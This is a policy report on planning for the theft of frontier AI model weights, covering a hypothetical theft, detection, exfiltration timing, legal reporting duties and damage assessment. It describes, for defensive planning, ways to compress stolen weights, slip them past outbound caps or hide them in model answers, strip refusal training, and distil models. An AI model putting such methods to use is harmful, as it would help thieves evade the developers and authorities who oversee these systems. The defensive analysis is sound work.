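# Contingency planning for the aftermath of frontier AI model weight theft

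## What weight theft is and why to plan for it

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does its tasks well, and the final weights hold whatever it has learned. Weight theft means copying them without permission. It matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, because a state that cannot yet build such a model could acquire one by copying it. Almost all public writing on the subject is American and describes China as the likely thief. The Chinese government rejects accusations that it sponsors hacking.

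As of December 2025, no government or AI company had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights. A year later, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on the security of the American labs, still treats such a theft as a possibility. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that weights are safe. A state that steals weights gains by hiding it, and the company may not know about the theft or may not want its customers and investors to know.

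### Why a copy is enough

Training a frontier model takes months of work on a very large number of specialised chips. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer chips. A program loads the weights into the chips' memory, turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by the weights layer after layer, and reads off the next fragment of the answer, repeating the cycle for each new fragment. None of this requires the company that trained the model, so anyone with the weights, software that fits the model's design and enough suitable chips can run it.

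Companies that publish their models' weights have shown many times that other people can then run the models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that harmless open-weights models cost nothing beyond the compute, or computing power, needed to run them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the premise that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. A thief, unlike the public, wants to keep its copy to itself, but the developer has no more control over a stolen copy than over a published one. This came close to being tested in March 2023, when someone posted online the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating.

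A developer cannot cancel stolen weights as it could a stolen password, because they work on any machine that can hold them, without contacting anyone. It also cannot watch what the thief does with them. When customers use a model through a company's own service, every request passes through that company's computers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers cyber misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and in each case the company disrupted the activity and adjusted its safeguards based on what it had learned. It could not disrupt misuse of a stolen copy or adjust that copy's safeguards.

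Most safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring and account bans, run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect stolen weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is' reading of a long company document, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5 generally, behind broad filters, and offers Mythos 5 by invitation only because of its hacking ability. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have Mythos 5. The training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but a thief can remove its effect by training the model further.

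### Distillation, stolen access and stolen secrets

Distillation, the practice behind a US–Chinese dispute in 2026, means training one model on the answers of another, so no weights leave the developer. The imitator needs many answers. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the imitating model then measurably improves at high-risk work such as coding or cyber-offence. While the attack is under way, the developer can close accounts or have a second model paraphrase the visible reasoning that would help an imitator most. Even if the attack succeeds, the result is a different model, usually a weaker one.

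Stolen access is even more limited. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors had been using the model on Anthropic's machines, so the company could shut them out, and no weights had left.

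Stolen code or research secrets take longer to benefit a thief than stolen weights do. Training programs, data recipes and unpublished methods help a rival build its next model, but the rival still needs chips and months of work. Stolen weights provide a finished model immediately but reveal less about how to build a better one. They also become outdated sooner as newer models surpass them, while a good training method can stay useful for several generations of models. An intruder with enough time inside a company's network might well take both.

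According to the blog's summary, Anthropic argues that tighter customer checks and better defences against distillation make the legitimate-looking routes to a model harder to use, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

### RAND's security levels and where the developers stand

RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security work, published the usual scale for measuring weight security in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale has five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. It covers both physical and digital routes to the weights.

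| Level | Attacker the developer can stop | RAND's rough measure of the attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an opening | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
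| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), and Reuters could not verify the story. The story also cited Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has since researched how well both companies protect themselves. She said that neither company fully reaches SL3 and that defending against a state like China requires much more.

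Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact grade, since an outsider can miss both controls and holes, and "just below SL3" is a fine distinction. It matters much less for theft by states, which the table puts at SL4 and SL5, because Anthropic's own account is consistent with the reviews at those levels.

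Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, describes how the company protects its weights. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, the protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack with chains of new zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them). Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers too. The report lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a cap on how fast data can leave the network. The public version withholds caveats on six of the ten and does not identify which six. Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing sites are coming online at providers whose security varies.

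### Can anyone keep out a top state?

Some people think no company can keep capable attackers from stealing its model weights, and recent events lend them some support. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) summarizes a New York Times story of December 4, in which US officials suspect hackers with ties to China of breaching several government agencies. The targets included sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. If those agencies cannot keep such attackers out, a software company probably can't either. Smaller groups have also broken into AI companies. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, breached OpenAI in 2026. Data center buildings may be a problem too. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris,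 who co-wrote a study of data-center security, says dozens of sites might be impossible to refit to the necessary standard.

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, disagrees, arguing that protecting weights is hard but feasible and worth it. One point in favour of his view is that an attacker who gets into a network must still get several terabytes out unnoticed. A model's weights are a few very large files that hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to move off the company's machines, unlike a spy agency's secrets, which are scattered over millions of documents that thousands of people need to read.

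The companies have also yet to fully adopt some known security measures. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta reports that Rosen lists three: cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling the supply chain more tightly, and letting fewer employees near sensitive information. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its own specialists. The labs are already recruiting former intelligence staff, reportedly including people from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

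Much of this dispute is about what companies would have to give up for better security and how long it would take to put in place. Rosen's measures would slow the development of new models, and if only one company adopted them, it would lose ground to its competitors. This is a good reason to take seriously the view of Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". But even if a requirement took effect tomorrow, the companies would need years to rebuild data centers and supply chains, and they would be training valuable models during that time.

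The case for planning does not depend on theft being inevitable. Suppose that five developers each run an independent 5% risk per year of losing frontier weights to a state. Over three years, the chance that at least one loses weights this way is about 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The 5% is invented, but someone who thinks that weights can be protected could accept a figure like it for the years before the protection exists.

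Another worry is that planning for theft breeds complacency. A board with a detailed response plan may come to accept theft as a normal business risk, and a government may conclude that weights will leak anyway and stop pressing for security. The usual reply is that preparing for theft also helps prevent it. To establish quickly what an intruder took, a company needs complete logs, a short list of people with access and an exact record of where every copy of the weights is stored, all of which make theft harder. Writing the plan also requires someone to record how little can be recovered after a theft, which is an argument for spending more on prevention.

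That reply seems mostly right. Neuberger already sees a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on security, and the pressure to build models quickly explains it well enough without contingency plans. A stronger version of the worry is that a company might cite its response plan as a reason to train or keep a dangerous model behind SL3 defences. No response gets the weights back, so a plan should never substitute for a missing level of security.

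### The example theft

A good response depends on sizes and dates, so this report uses a hypothetical case with specific numbers, called "the example theft". A state copies an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model has 3 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 3 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. The model is six months ahead of the state's own best model. The company that built the stolen model ("the developer") discovers the theft 30 days after the copying. "The rival" refers to the state or its AI project.

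Transferring 3 terabytes out of a developer's network takes a little under seven hours at one gigabit per second and about 28 days at ten megabits per second. A cap on outgoing traffic therefore cannot stop a patient thief, but it gives the developer weeks to notice the theft.

The other deadline runs from the day of the theft. If the rival's own research keeps its pace, it would have matched the stolen model on its own after six months. One of those months has passed by the time the theft is discovered, which leaves five. If a countermeasure takes six months to work, the rival could have had a comparable model by then anyway. Five months is probably an upper limit, because the rival can use the stolen model to speed up its research.

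Within that time, the developer and its government must make a series of decisions, several of them before they have the facts they would like. For example, warnings about vulnerable software cannot wait until investigators are sure who the thief was.

- How much evidence should the developer want before it treats an intrusion as a theft of weights, when should it cut the intruder off, and whom should it tell?
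- Did the intruder take only the weights or also code and research, and what can the rival now do that it could not do before?
- Should the government name the rival in public, and with what degree of confidence?
- How will anyone recognise the stolen model if the rival puts it to use under another name?
- Are protests, indictments or sanctions worth their diplomatic cost?
- Should the government tighten controls on the chips that the rival needs to run the model?
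- Who finds and fixes the flaws that the model could exploit, and in what order?
- Should the government try to sabotage the rival's AI project, at the risk of retaliation?
- Should the developer release the model so that defenders have it too, restrict it further, or retire it?
- With its lead over the rival mostly gone, should the developer's side speed up, slow down or negotiate?

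## Confirming, containing and reporting a theft in the first days

In the example theft, the developer learns that its weights were copied 30 days after it happened. It can no longer protect those weights, but the intruder may still be inside its network, and some of the evidence may soon expire.

### How a theft comes to light

Unusual outbound traffic is the sign most likely to reveal a theft while the weights are still being transferred. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a server running a model behaves predictably, taking in requests and sending back answers in a fixed format. Software can check whether outgoing data looks like answers. But the load on such servers varies a lot, which makes a theft somewhat harder to detect.

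An insider may confess to the theft, or a colleague may report them. A confession can establish exactly what was taken and when, which network traffic records may not show, because an insider can carry 3 terabytes out of the building on one drive.

A tip from an intelligence agency may be correct but hard to use. An agency that has seen the stolen files on a rival's machines will want to hide how it saw them, so it may not give the developer file names or dates. Few of the developer's staff will have the clearance to ask for more detail.

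The model may also turn up elsewhere, for instance behind a rival's service whose answers closely resemble those of the developer's model. By then the rival has had time to use it, and the developer must still rule out distillation, in which the rival trains its own model on outputs from the developer's model.

The first clue to a theft can be small. In 2020, FireEye, an American security company, uncovered a large Russian espionage campaign after its staff asked an employee about a second phone registered to that person's account.

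### How much warning the developer gets

Transferring the full copy's 24 trillion bits at one gigabit per second takes 24,000 seconds, or about 6.7 hours, so a theft that begins when the staff go home can finish before they return. A cap on outbound data lengthens the transfer proportionally, but the thief can shorten it again by compressing the weights.

Ordinary compression has to leave a model fast to run, but a thief doesn't need that. Brown and colleagues tested how much further compression can go without that constraint. Their method replaces groups of weights with the nearest entries in a small codebook, does the same with the remaining error, and later repairs the damage with some extra training. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per parameter to about one. After the extra training, which used only about 0.01% as much text as the original training, it scored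 54.9% on a broad knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original model.

At one bit per parameter, the model in the example theft shrinks from 3 terabytes to 375 gigabytes.

| Outbound limit | Full copy (3 terabytes) | Compressed copy (375 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 6.7 hours | 50 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.8 days | 8.3 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 28 days | 3.5 days |
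| 1 megabit per second | 9 months | 35 days |

The times for compressed weights may be too favourable to the thief. The same method reduced the performance of the larger Qwen2-7B by 5 percentage points at three bits per parameter and by 22 points at one and a half, although the researchers gave that model much less repair training. They suspect that bigger models compress better, but they base this on the size of the errors in Llama-3-70B's compressed weights and did not fully test what the compressed model could still do.

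A cap helps only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes. If the developer has a chance *p* of noticing on any given day, its chance of noticing within *T* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With *p* at 5%, the chance is 76% over 28 days but only 16% over 3.5 days. Brown and colleagues assume a careful thief and a *p* of 0.1%, which gives the developer less than a 3% chance even over 28 days.

A developer can also inspect everything that leaves, which forces the thief to hide the weights inside the model's ordinary answers to fake customers. The paper gives the time this takes, in days, as

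*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the bits each account receives per day, *N* the number of fake accounts and *s* the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The researchers allow at most 200,000 accounts and one hidden bit in ten. If each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day, the full copy in the example theft takes 98 days and the compressed one 12. With text alone, the times are nearly 14 years and about 20 months. The model in the example is unreleased and has no customers, so a developer that kept it on separate machines would leave the thief even less traffic to hide in.

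### Confirming it and keeping the evidence

Investigators start from a list of every machine that holds the weights. They check who read the complete files and with whose credentials, then compare those reads with the traffic that left the network. Encryption usually hides the content of that traffic, so they can see only its volume, timing and destination. A search for a 3-terabyte outflow would miss a copy compressed to an eighth of that size. Compressing the weights takes heavy computation on the developer's own servers, so unexplained jobs there are also worth looking for.

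Often the records will show that an intruder could read the weights and that unexplained data left the developer's systems, but not that the data was the weights. The developer should probably act on this evidence without waiting for proof. A false alarm would mean some weeks of expensive work and some embarrassment, while waiting would use up part of the five months the developer has left.

If a developer obtains the stolen copy, a forensic watermark could settle some of these cases by showing when the copy was taken and from which server. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit code for the time and server in one layer of a model. Adding the code took a tenth of a second, and they could still read all of it after further training. They did not test whether a thief who looks for the mark can remove it.

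Evidence disappears at different speeds, so investigators collect the most fragile first. They copy a server's working memory before shutting the server down, because the memory can hold the intruder's programs and encryption keys and is lost when the power goes off. Next they make disk images, which are bit-for-bit copies that include deleted files, and compute a digital fingerprint of each image so they can later prove nobody altered it. They also move the logs to storage that the intruder cannot reach and stop all automatic deletion.

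Automatic deletion of logs could ruin the investigation in the example theft. If the thief kept to ten megabits per second, the copying began 58 days before the discovery and ended 30 days before it. A company that keeps traffic logs for 30 days would have just deleted its last records of the transfer. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2023, after hackers it linked to China used one of its signing keys to read US officials' email. It never established how they got the key, and said it no longer had logs that could have shown the theft.

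### Expelling the intruder or watching first

To remove an intruder, the developer has to close every way in at nearly the same time by blocking the outside machines that control the break-in, replacing all passwords and keys, and rebuilding the affected computers from clean copies. If the developer misses one, the intruder learns of the discovery and returns with different tools. This is the main argument for watching the intruder for a while first, which can also reveal what the intruder is looking for and help identify who is responsible.

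The government gains most from watching the intruder, because it wants to know who they are and who else they have attacked, but the developer carries most of the risk. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in its incident-handling guide that delaying containment is dangerous, and that a company that knowingly lets a break-in continue may be liable if the intruder uses its machines to attack others.

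If the weights are still being copied out, the developer should cut the connection at once, since part of a model is worth much less than all of it. In the example theft the copy is complete, so continuing to watch the intruder mainly risks the next model and the company's research. Caps on outbound data protect research poorly, since ten gigabytes of code and documents would get through a ten-megabit-per-second limit in a little over two hours. Watching for a few days seems defensible if the developer first disconnects the machines that hold its weights and most valuable code, but watching for weeks would be hard to justify.

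Meanwhile the response team should talk by phone or on clean laptops, because the intruder may be reading the company's chat.

### OpenAI's silence in 2023

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging early in 2023. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times story that revealed the breach, the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an employee forum but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The breach became public only in July 2024.

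According to the newspaper's two sources, the executives' reasons were that no customer or partner information had leaked and that they saw no threat to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

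The executives based their decision not to inform the authorities on a judgement about who the hacker was. They may have been right, but the authorities were better placed to check. A developer that loses weights could easily reason the same way, since the people who decide whether to report a theft are also the ones a report would embarrass.

### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, few binding rules would make an American developer report the example theft.

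| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does a theft without injury count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Theft of weights that causes death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | California Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same, or a reasonable belief that it has happened | 72 hours; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
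| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, or reasonable suspicion of one | 5 days from awareness | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Yes |
| US securities rule (in force for listed companies) | The company's finding that an incident is material | 4 business days from that finding | Investors, through a public filing | Yes, if material |
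| US critical infrastructure rule, CIRCIA (not yet final) | Reasonable belief that a substantial cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours | The cybersecurity agency CISA | Probably, if the rule covers the developer |

California and New York both have laws that cover the theft of model weights, but their definitions exclude nearly every case. In California, unauthorised access to weights or their removal counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Incidents that meet this definition must be reported, according to Brookings, a research institute. The New York State Senate's amended text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording in its definition. The act's 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only to events that already meet that definition. The act also covers only models trained with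 more than 10²⁶ operations and developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which may leave out an unreleased model kept in another state.

New York nearly adopted a broader rule. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered the theft of weights if the theft gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A theft by a hostile state would probably have met that test. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won the 72-hour deadline from a governor who had proposed 15 days. That deadline is short, but the event that triggers it may come months after the theft or not at all. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the act's effective date.

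The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written for general-purpose AI, comes closest to what a response needs. The developer's first report must cover the dates, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's end. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can choose other ways to comply with the EU's AI Act. It is also unclear whether the code applies to an unreleased model, and a developer's lawyers would certainly raise this. The code covers a model's whole life, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development before they reach the market.

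The securities rule was written for investors, and its timing reflects that. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* sets out the four-day filing deadline, and *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a data vendor, explains that the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but that can still take weeks. The theft of its most valuable model would surely matter to shareholders. The US attorney general can have the filing delayed if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Developers without listed shares have no duty to file.

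CIRCIA, the federal law on critical infrastructure, would send news of a theft to CISA, an agency better placed to use it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on November 10 that the final rule had been under White House review since October 1. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a "substantial cyber incident" triggers the duty to report. The statute's wording includes a substantial loss of confidentiality, which fits a theft of weights. The duty will apply to organisations in 16 infrastructure sectors, according to Inside Privacy. AI is not one of them, though a large developer might count as part of the information technology sector. A separate rule, which Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, describes as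 nearly finished, will give contractors 72 hours to report breaches of sensitive government information, which would not normally include a company's own weights.

### Disclosure or silence

For now, an unlisted American developer whose weights were stolen could lawfully keep the theft from the US government if it caused no immediate harm. The developer would have reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of losing customers, being sued or jeopardizing its next round of funding. An intelligence agency may also prefer silence, to protect the source of a tip or to keep watching. Silence also benefits the rival, because the owners of vulnerable software don't know that they should hurry to secure it. Disclosure helps those owners and other developers, who can search their own networks for the same intruder.

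Banks have made a serious case against early public disclosure. According to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, argues that attackers can now use AI to turn a public breach notice into a working attack at machine speed. Confidential reports to the government, by contrast, make everyone safer, the banks say. Their argument applies to weight theft as long as the vulnerability the thief used remains open, at the developer or at other companies with the same software. It supports delaying the announcement by days or weeks and leaving out the technical details.

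The developer can delay the public announcement until the intruder is out and the most exposed software owners have been warned privately. A longer silence would mostly benefit the rival, which already knows about the theft. This delay is no reason to keep the theft from the government. Mascellino notes that CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure, so the developer can tell CISA and the FBI on the day it has good grounds to suspect a theft. If the early report turns out to be wrong, the developer can correct it.

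## Assessing what was taken and what it lets the thief do

Before a government can choose a response, it needs to know what the thief obtained and what the thief can now do that it could not before. Intelligence agencies call this inquiry a damage assessment.

### Who assesses the damage, and how

*Damage Assessments*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence agencies to carry out an assessment whenever a known or suspected leak of classified intelligence may harm national security. The head of the affected agency runs the assessment, but if the leak affects several agencies, they work together under the national counterintelligence executive.

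The assessors identify the lost material, describe how it got out and estimate the damage. They also judge how likely the thief is to pass the material on and where more damage will follow if nobody acts. They must not unduly disrupt a criminal investigation.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out how analysts should express likelihood and confidence. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. To avoid confusion, analysts may not give a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In the example theft, they might write that the rival very likely has the complete weights, then add in the next sentence that they have only moderate confidence in this judgement because the developer deleted half of its traffic logs.

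The directive covers classified intelligence, which a private company's weights normally are not. So if a state stole them, the directive would not require any intelligence agency to assess the damage, and someone would have to order an assessment separately.

### The W88 warhead

In 1995, an informant gave the CIA a secret Chinese document with design information on the W88, the most advanced American nuclear warhead. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair, puts the suspected leak between 1984 and 1988. The full damage assessment began only in February 1999, after a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox asked for one.

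According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), CIA director George Tenet put Robert Walpole, an intelligence officer for nuclear programs, in charge of a damage assessment team from the intelligence agencies, the FBI, the Defense and Energy departments and the weapons laboratories. Walpole told the team to separate what they knew, what they didn't know, what they couldn't know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience. A panel of outside experts then reviewed the assessment, and Tenet released the main findings on April 21.

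According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, espionage had "probably accelerated" China's development of new nuclear weapons by steering it away from less promising designs. The assessment team could not say by how much. China had also learned from publications, conferences, foreign scientists and its own research, and the relative contribution of each "cannot be determined". The team did not know whether China had any blueprints, but thought China was more likely to use the American information in its own designs than to copy a warhead.

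A month later, the Cox Committee's *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* gave a more alarming account. The committee wrote that China had stolen classified information on seven warheads and had saved years of effort. It argued in part that China could not have developed such warheads by itself with only the 45 nuclear tests it had conducted by 1996, against about 1,030 by the United States. This argument is weaker than it looks, since a latecomer can learn from decades of published work and may need fewer tests. The committee also admitted that it was hard to assess how much the theft had sped up China's work, "because so much is unknown".

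The Chinese government denied the theft, saying that a country with atomic and hydrogen bombs would naturally master the neutron bomb on its own. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had taken part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists, also argued that China had made important advances without espionage. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president's intelligence advisory board endorsed Walpole's assessment and rejected both extreme views, that China had learned very little and that it had nearly duplicated the W88.

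The board's position seems the best supported. If the rival already has a strong AI programme, assessors will probably be able to say that a theft helped it but not by how much. An excellent Chinese model a year after the example theft would prove little, because China might have built one anyway.

Stolen weights are in one respect easier to assess than stolen warhead secrets, because the developer still has an exact copy and can measure what the model can do. The developer should test a version without refusal training and with the best available tools, since the rival will probably run it that way. Testing can start the day the theft is discovered, but the results will be a lower limit on what the rival can do, because it has months to find better ways of using the model.

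The W88 case also shows how an inquiry can go wrong. The FBI first focused on one laboratory and one suspect. By October 2000, its investigators had turned largely to the Pentagon and its contractors, after intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained more missile technology than warhead secrets. The CIA determined that Chinese intelligence had directed the informant, though its analysts still thought the design information was genuine. China may have wanted to make its deterrent more credible or to set off a disruptive spy hunt. For similar reasons, a rival could plant a tip that it has stolen weights, so assessors should check any such tip against the developer's own records.

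### The Pentagon's procedure for contractors

The Pentagon has a more routine way to assess thefts from its contractors. The Department of Defense's contract clause *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires a contractor that discovers an intrusion to report it within 72 hours and to work out which computers, accounts and data the intruder compromised. The contractor must also keep images of the affected systems and its records of network traffic for at least 90 days so that the Pentagon can request them. A July 2026 memo from the renamed Department of War (2026) still relies on the clause.

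The Department of Defense's *Guidance to Stakeholders for Implementing Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement Clause 252.204-7012* (2015) describes how the department then assesses the damage. Each military service has a Damage Assessment Management Office, and another serves the rest of the department. The relevant office decides with the officials responsible for the programme whether it needs the contractor's data. If so, people who know the technology examine the files, including engineers, scientists, intelligence analysts and military staff. They write a classified report and an unclassified summary.

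This would suit stolen weights well, but the clause covers only sensitive information that a contractor receives or develops for a defence contract. A model built specially for the military might qualify, but a commercial model probably would not. If a contract lacks the clause, an assessment may count as a change to the contract under the Department of Defense's *PGI 204.7303-4 DoD damage assessment activities*. The parties might then have to negotiate terms before the investigation could proceed.

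A developer could follow the same steps voluntarily. It would have to give the government's assessors the test results and system images quickly, because 90 days is more than half of the five months that remain in the example theft.

### What else the intruder may have taken

Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks that an attacker who can steal weights has probably stolen many of the developer's secrets too. The assessors should therefore check what else the intruder could reach:

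- Inference code is the software that runs the model. A capable rival could write its own, but having the original would save it time, probably weeks. Code for Nvidia chips would need substantial changes to run on Huawei's.
- Training methods help the rival build its next model. Banerjee thinks that a thief could also extract some of them by questioning the model if the developer had trained it on internal documents. A reader of his essay doubted this, since current models do not reveal all the methods behind them.
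- Earlier checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saved during training. One from before the refusal training would spare the rival the work of removing it. A series of them would show what each stage of training achieved.
- Safety test results tell the rival what the model does best and which instructions bring out its dangerous abilities. They may also show how to get past the safeguards on the developer's other models.
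- Unpublished discoveries may include software flaws that the model has already found and nobody has fixed. The rival can exploit these without running the model at all.

In the example theft, a list of unfixed flaws would be the most urgent loss, because the rival could use it on the first day. Stolen training methods matter more over several years. The assessors should report on the two separately and not delay a warning about the flaws while they investigate the rest.

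### How many chips the rival needs

To run the stolen model, the rival needs enough chip memory to hold its 3 terabytes of weights. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, so 11 chips can hold one copy. Huawei lists its new Ascend 950DT with 144 or 96 gigabytes, as Lockwood records in his notes on AI hardware, so the rival would need 21 of the larger version or 32 of the smaller. Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server* has eight chips and 768 gigabytes, so four would be enough, and they fit in two ordinary racks.

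Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would halve these numbers at some cost in quality. But the minimum set of chips has little memory left for work. Each agent, meaning a copy of the model at work on its own task, needs memory for the text it is handling. The number of agents that can run at once on one copy of the weights is

*A* = (*N* × *m* − *W*) / *k*

where *N* is the number of chips, *m* the memory per chip, *W* the size of the weights and *k* the working memory per agent. Suppose each agent needs 10 gigabytes, enough for about 100,000 tokens (fragments of text), or some 250 pages, at 100 kilobytes per token. Eleven Rubin chips could then run 16 agents, and 32 of the smaller Huawei chips could run seven.

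Speed depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory. To give every agent one new token, the chips read the weights once and each agent's working memory once. If the agents fill the memory, each agent's speed in tokens per second is

*r* = *e* × *b* / *m*

where *b* is the chip's rated memory bandwidth and *e* the fraction that it achieves in practice. The table assumes one half. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the 950DT's bandwidth as 4 terabytes per second, and Rubin's is 22. The cabinet of 64 chips with 96 gigabytes each comes from Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD*.

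| | Nvidia Rubin | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 288 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 22 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Fewest chips that hold one copy | 11 | 32 |
| Chips per cabinet | 72 | 64 |
| Agents per cabinet | about 1,770 | about 310 |
| Speed of each agent | 38 tokens per second | 21 tokens per second |
| Chips for a cyber unit of 300 agents | 21 | 63 |
| Chips for a national deployment of 1 million agents | about 41,000 | about 204,000 |

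A cyber unit of 300 agents needs only one Huawei cabinet. Working around the clock, the agents would put in as many hours as 1,260 people on a 40-hour week. A national deployment of a million agents would need about 40,000 Rubin chips, and NVIDIA gives the power for a site of that size as 100 megawatts. The Huawei figure for a national deployment assumes a separate copy of the weights in each cabinet. If four cabinets shared a copy, the total would fall to about 119,000 Huawei chips.

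Huawei's own claims imply far higher speeds than the estimate above of about 100 tokens per second per chip. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* reports that the company promises 80.5 million tokens per second for its next system, the Atlas 960, more than four times the output of the Atlas 950. A full Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips would therefore produce up to 20 million tokens per second, or just under 2,500 per chip. A smaller model and shorter conversations could explain most of the gap. For example, one cabinet could serve ten times as many agents if each kept 10,000 tokens in memory instead of 100,000.

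The table may also overstate what the rival could do with its chips, because it leaves out the computation needed to read new text, which would slow agents that work through large amounts of code. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the national deployment still needs thousands of chips. The cyber unit needs at least enough chips to hold one copy of the model, and ten times the Huawei figure would be 630 chips, which a state could still set aside for a priority project.

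### How quickly a stolen model loses value

A stolen model is worth most while only the thief and the developer have a model that good. In the example theft, that period lasts at most six months. It ends sooner if another company publishes the weights of a comparable model. If that happened four months after the theft, the period would end three months after discovery instead of five.

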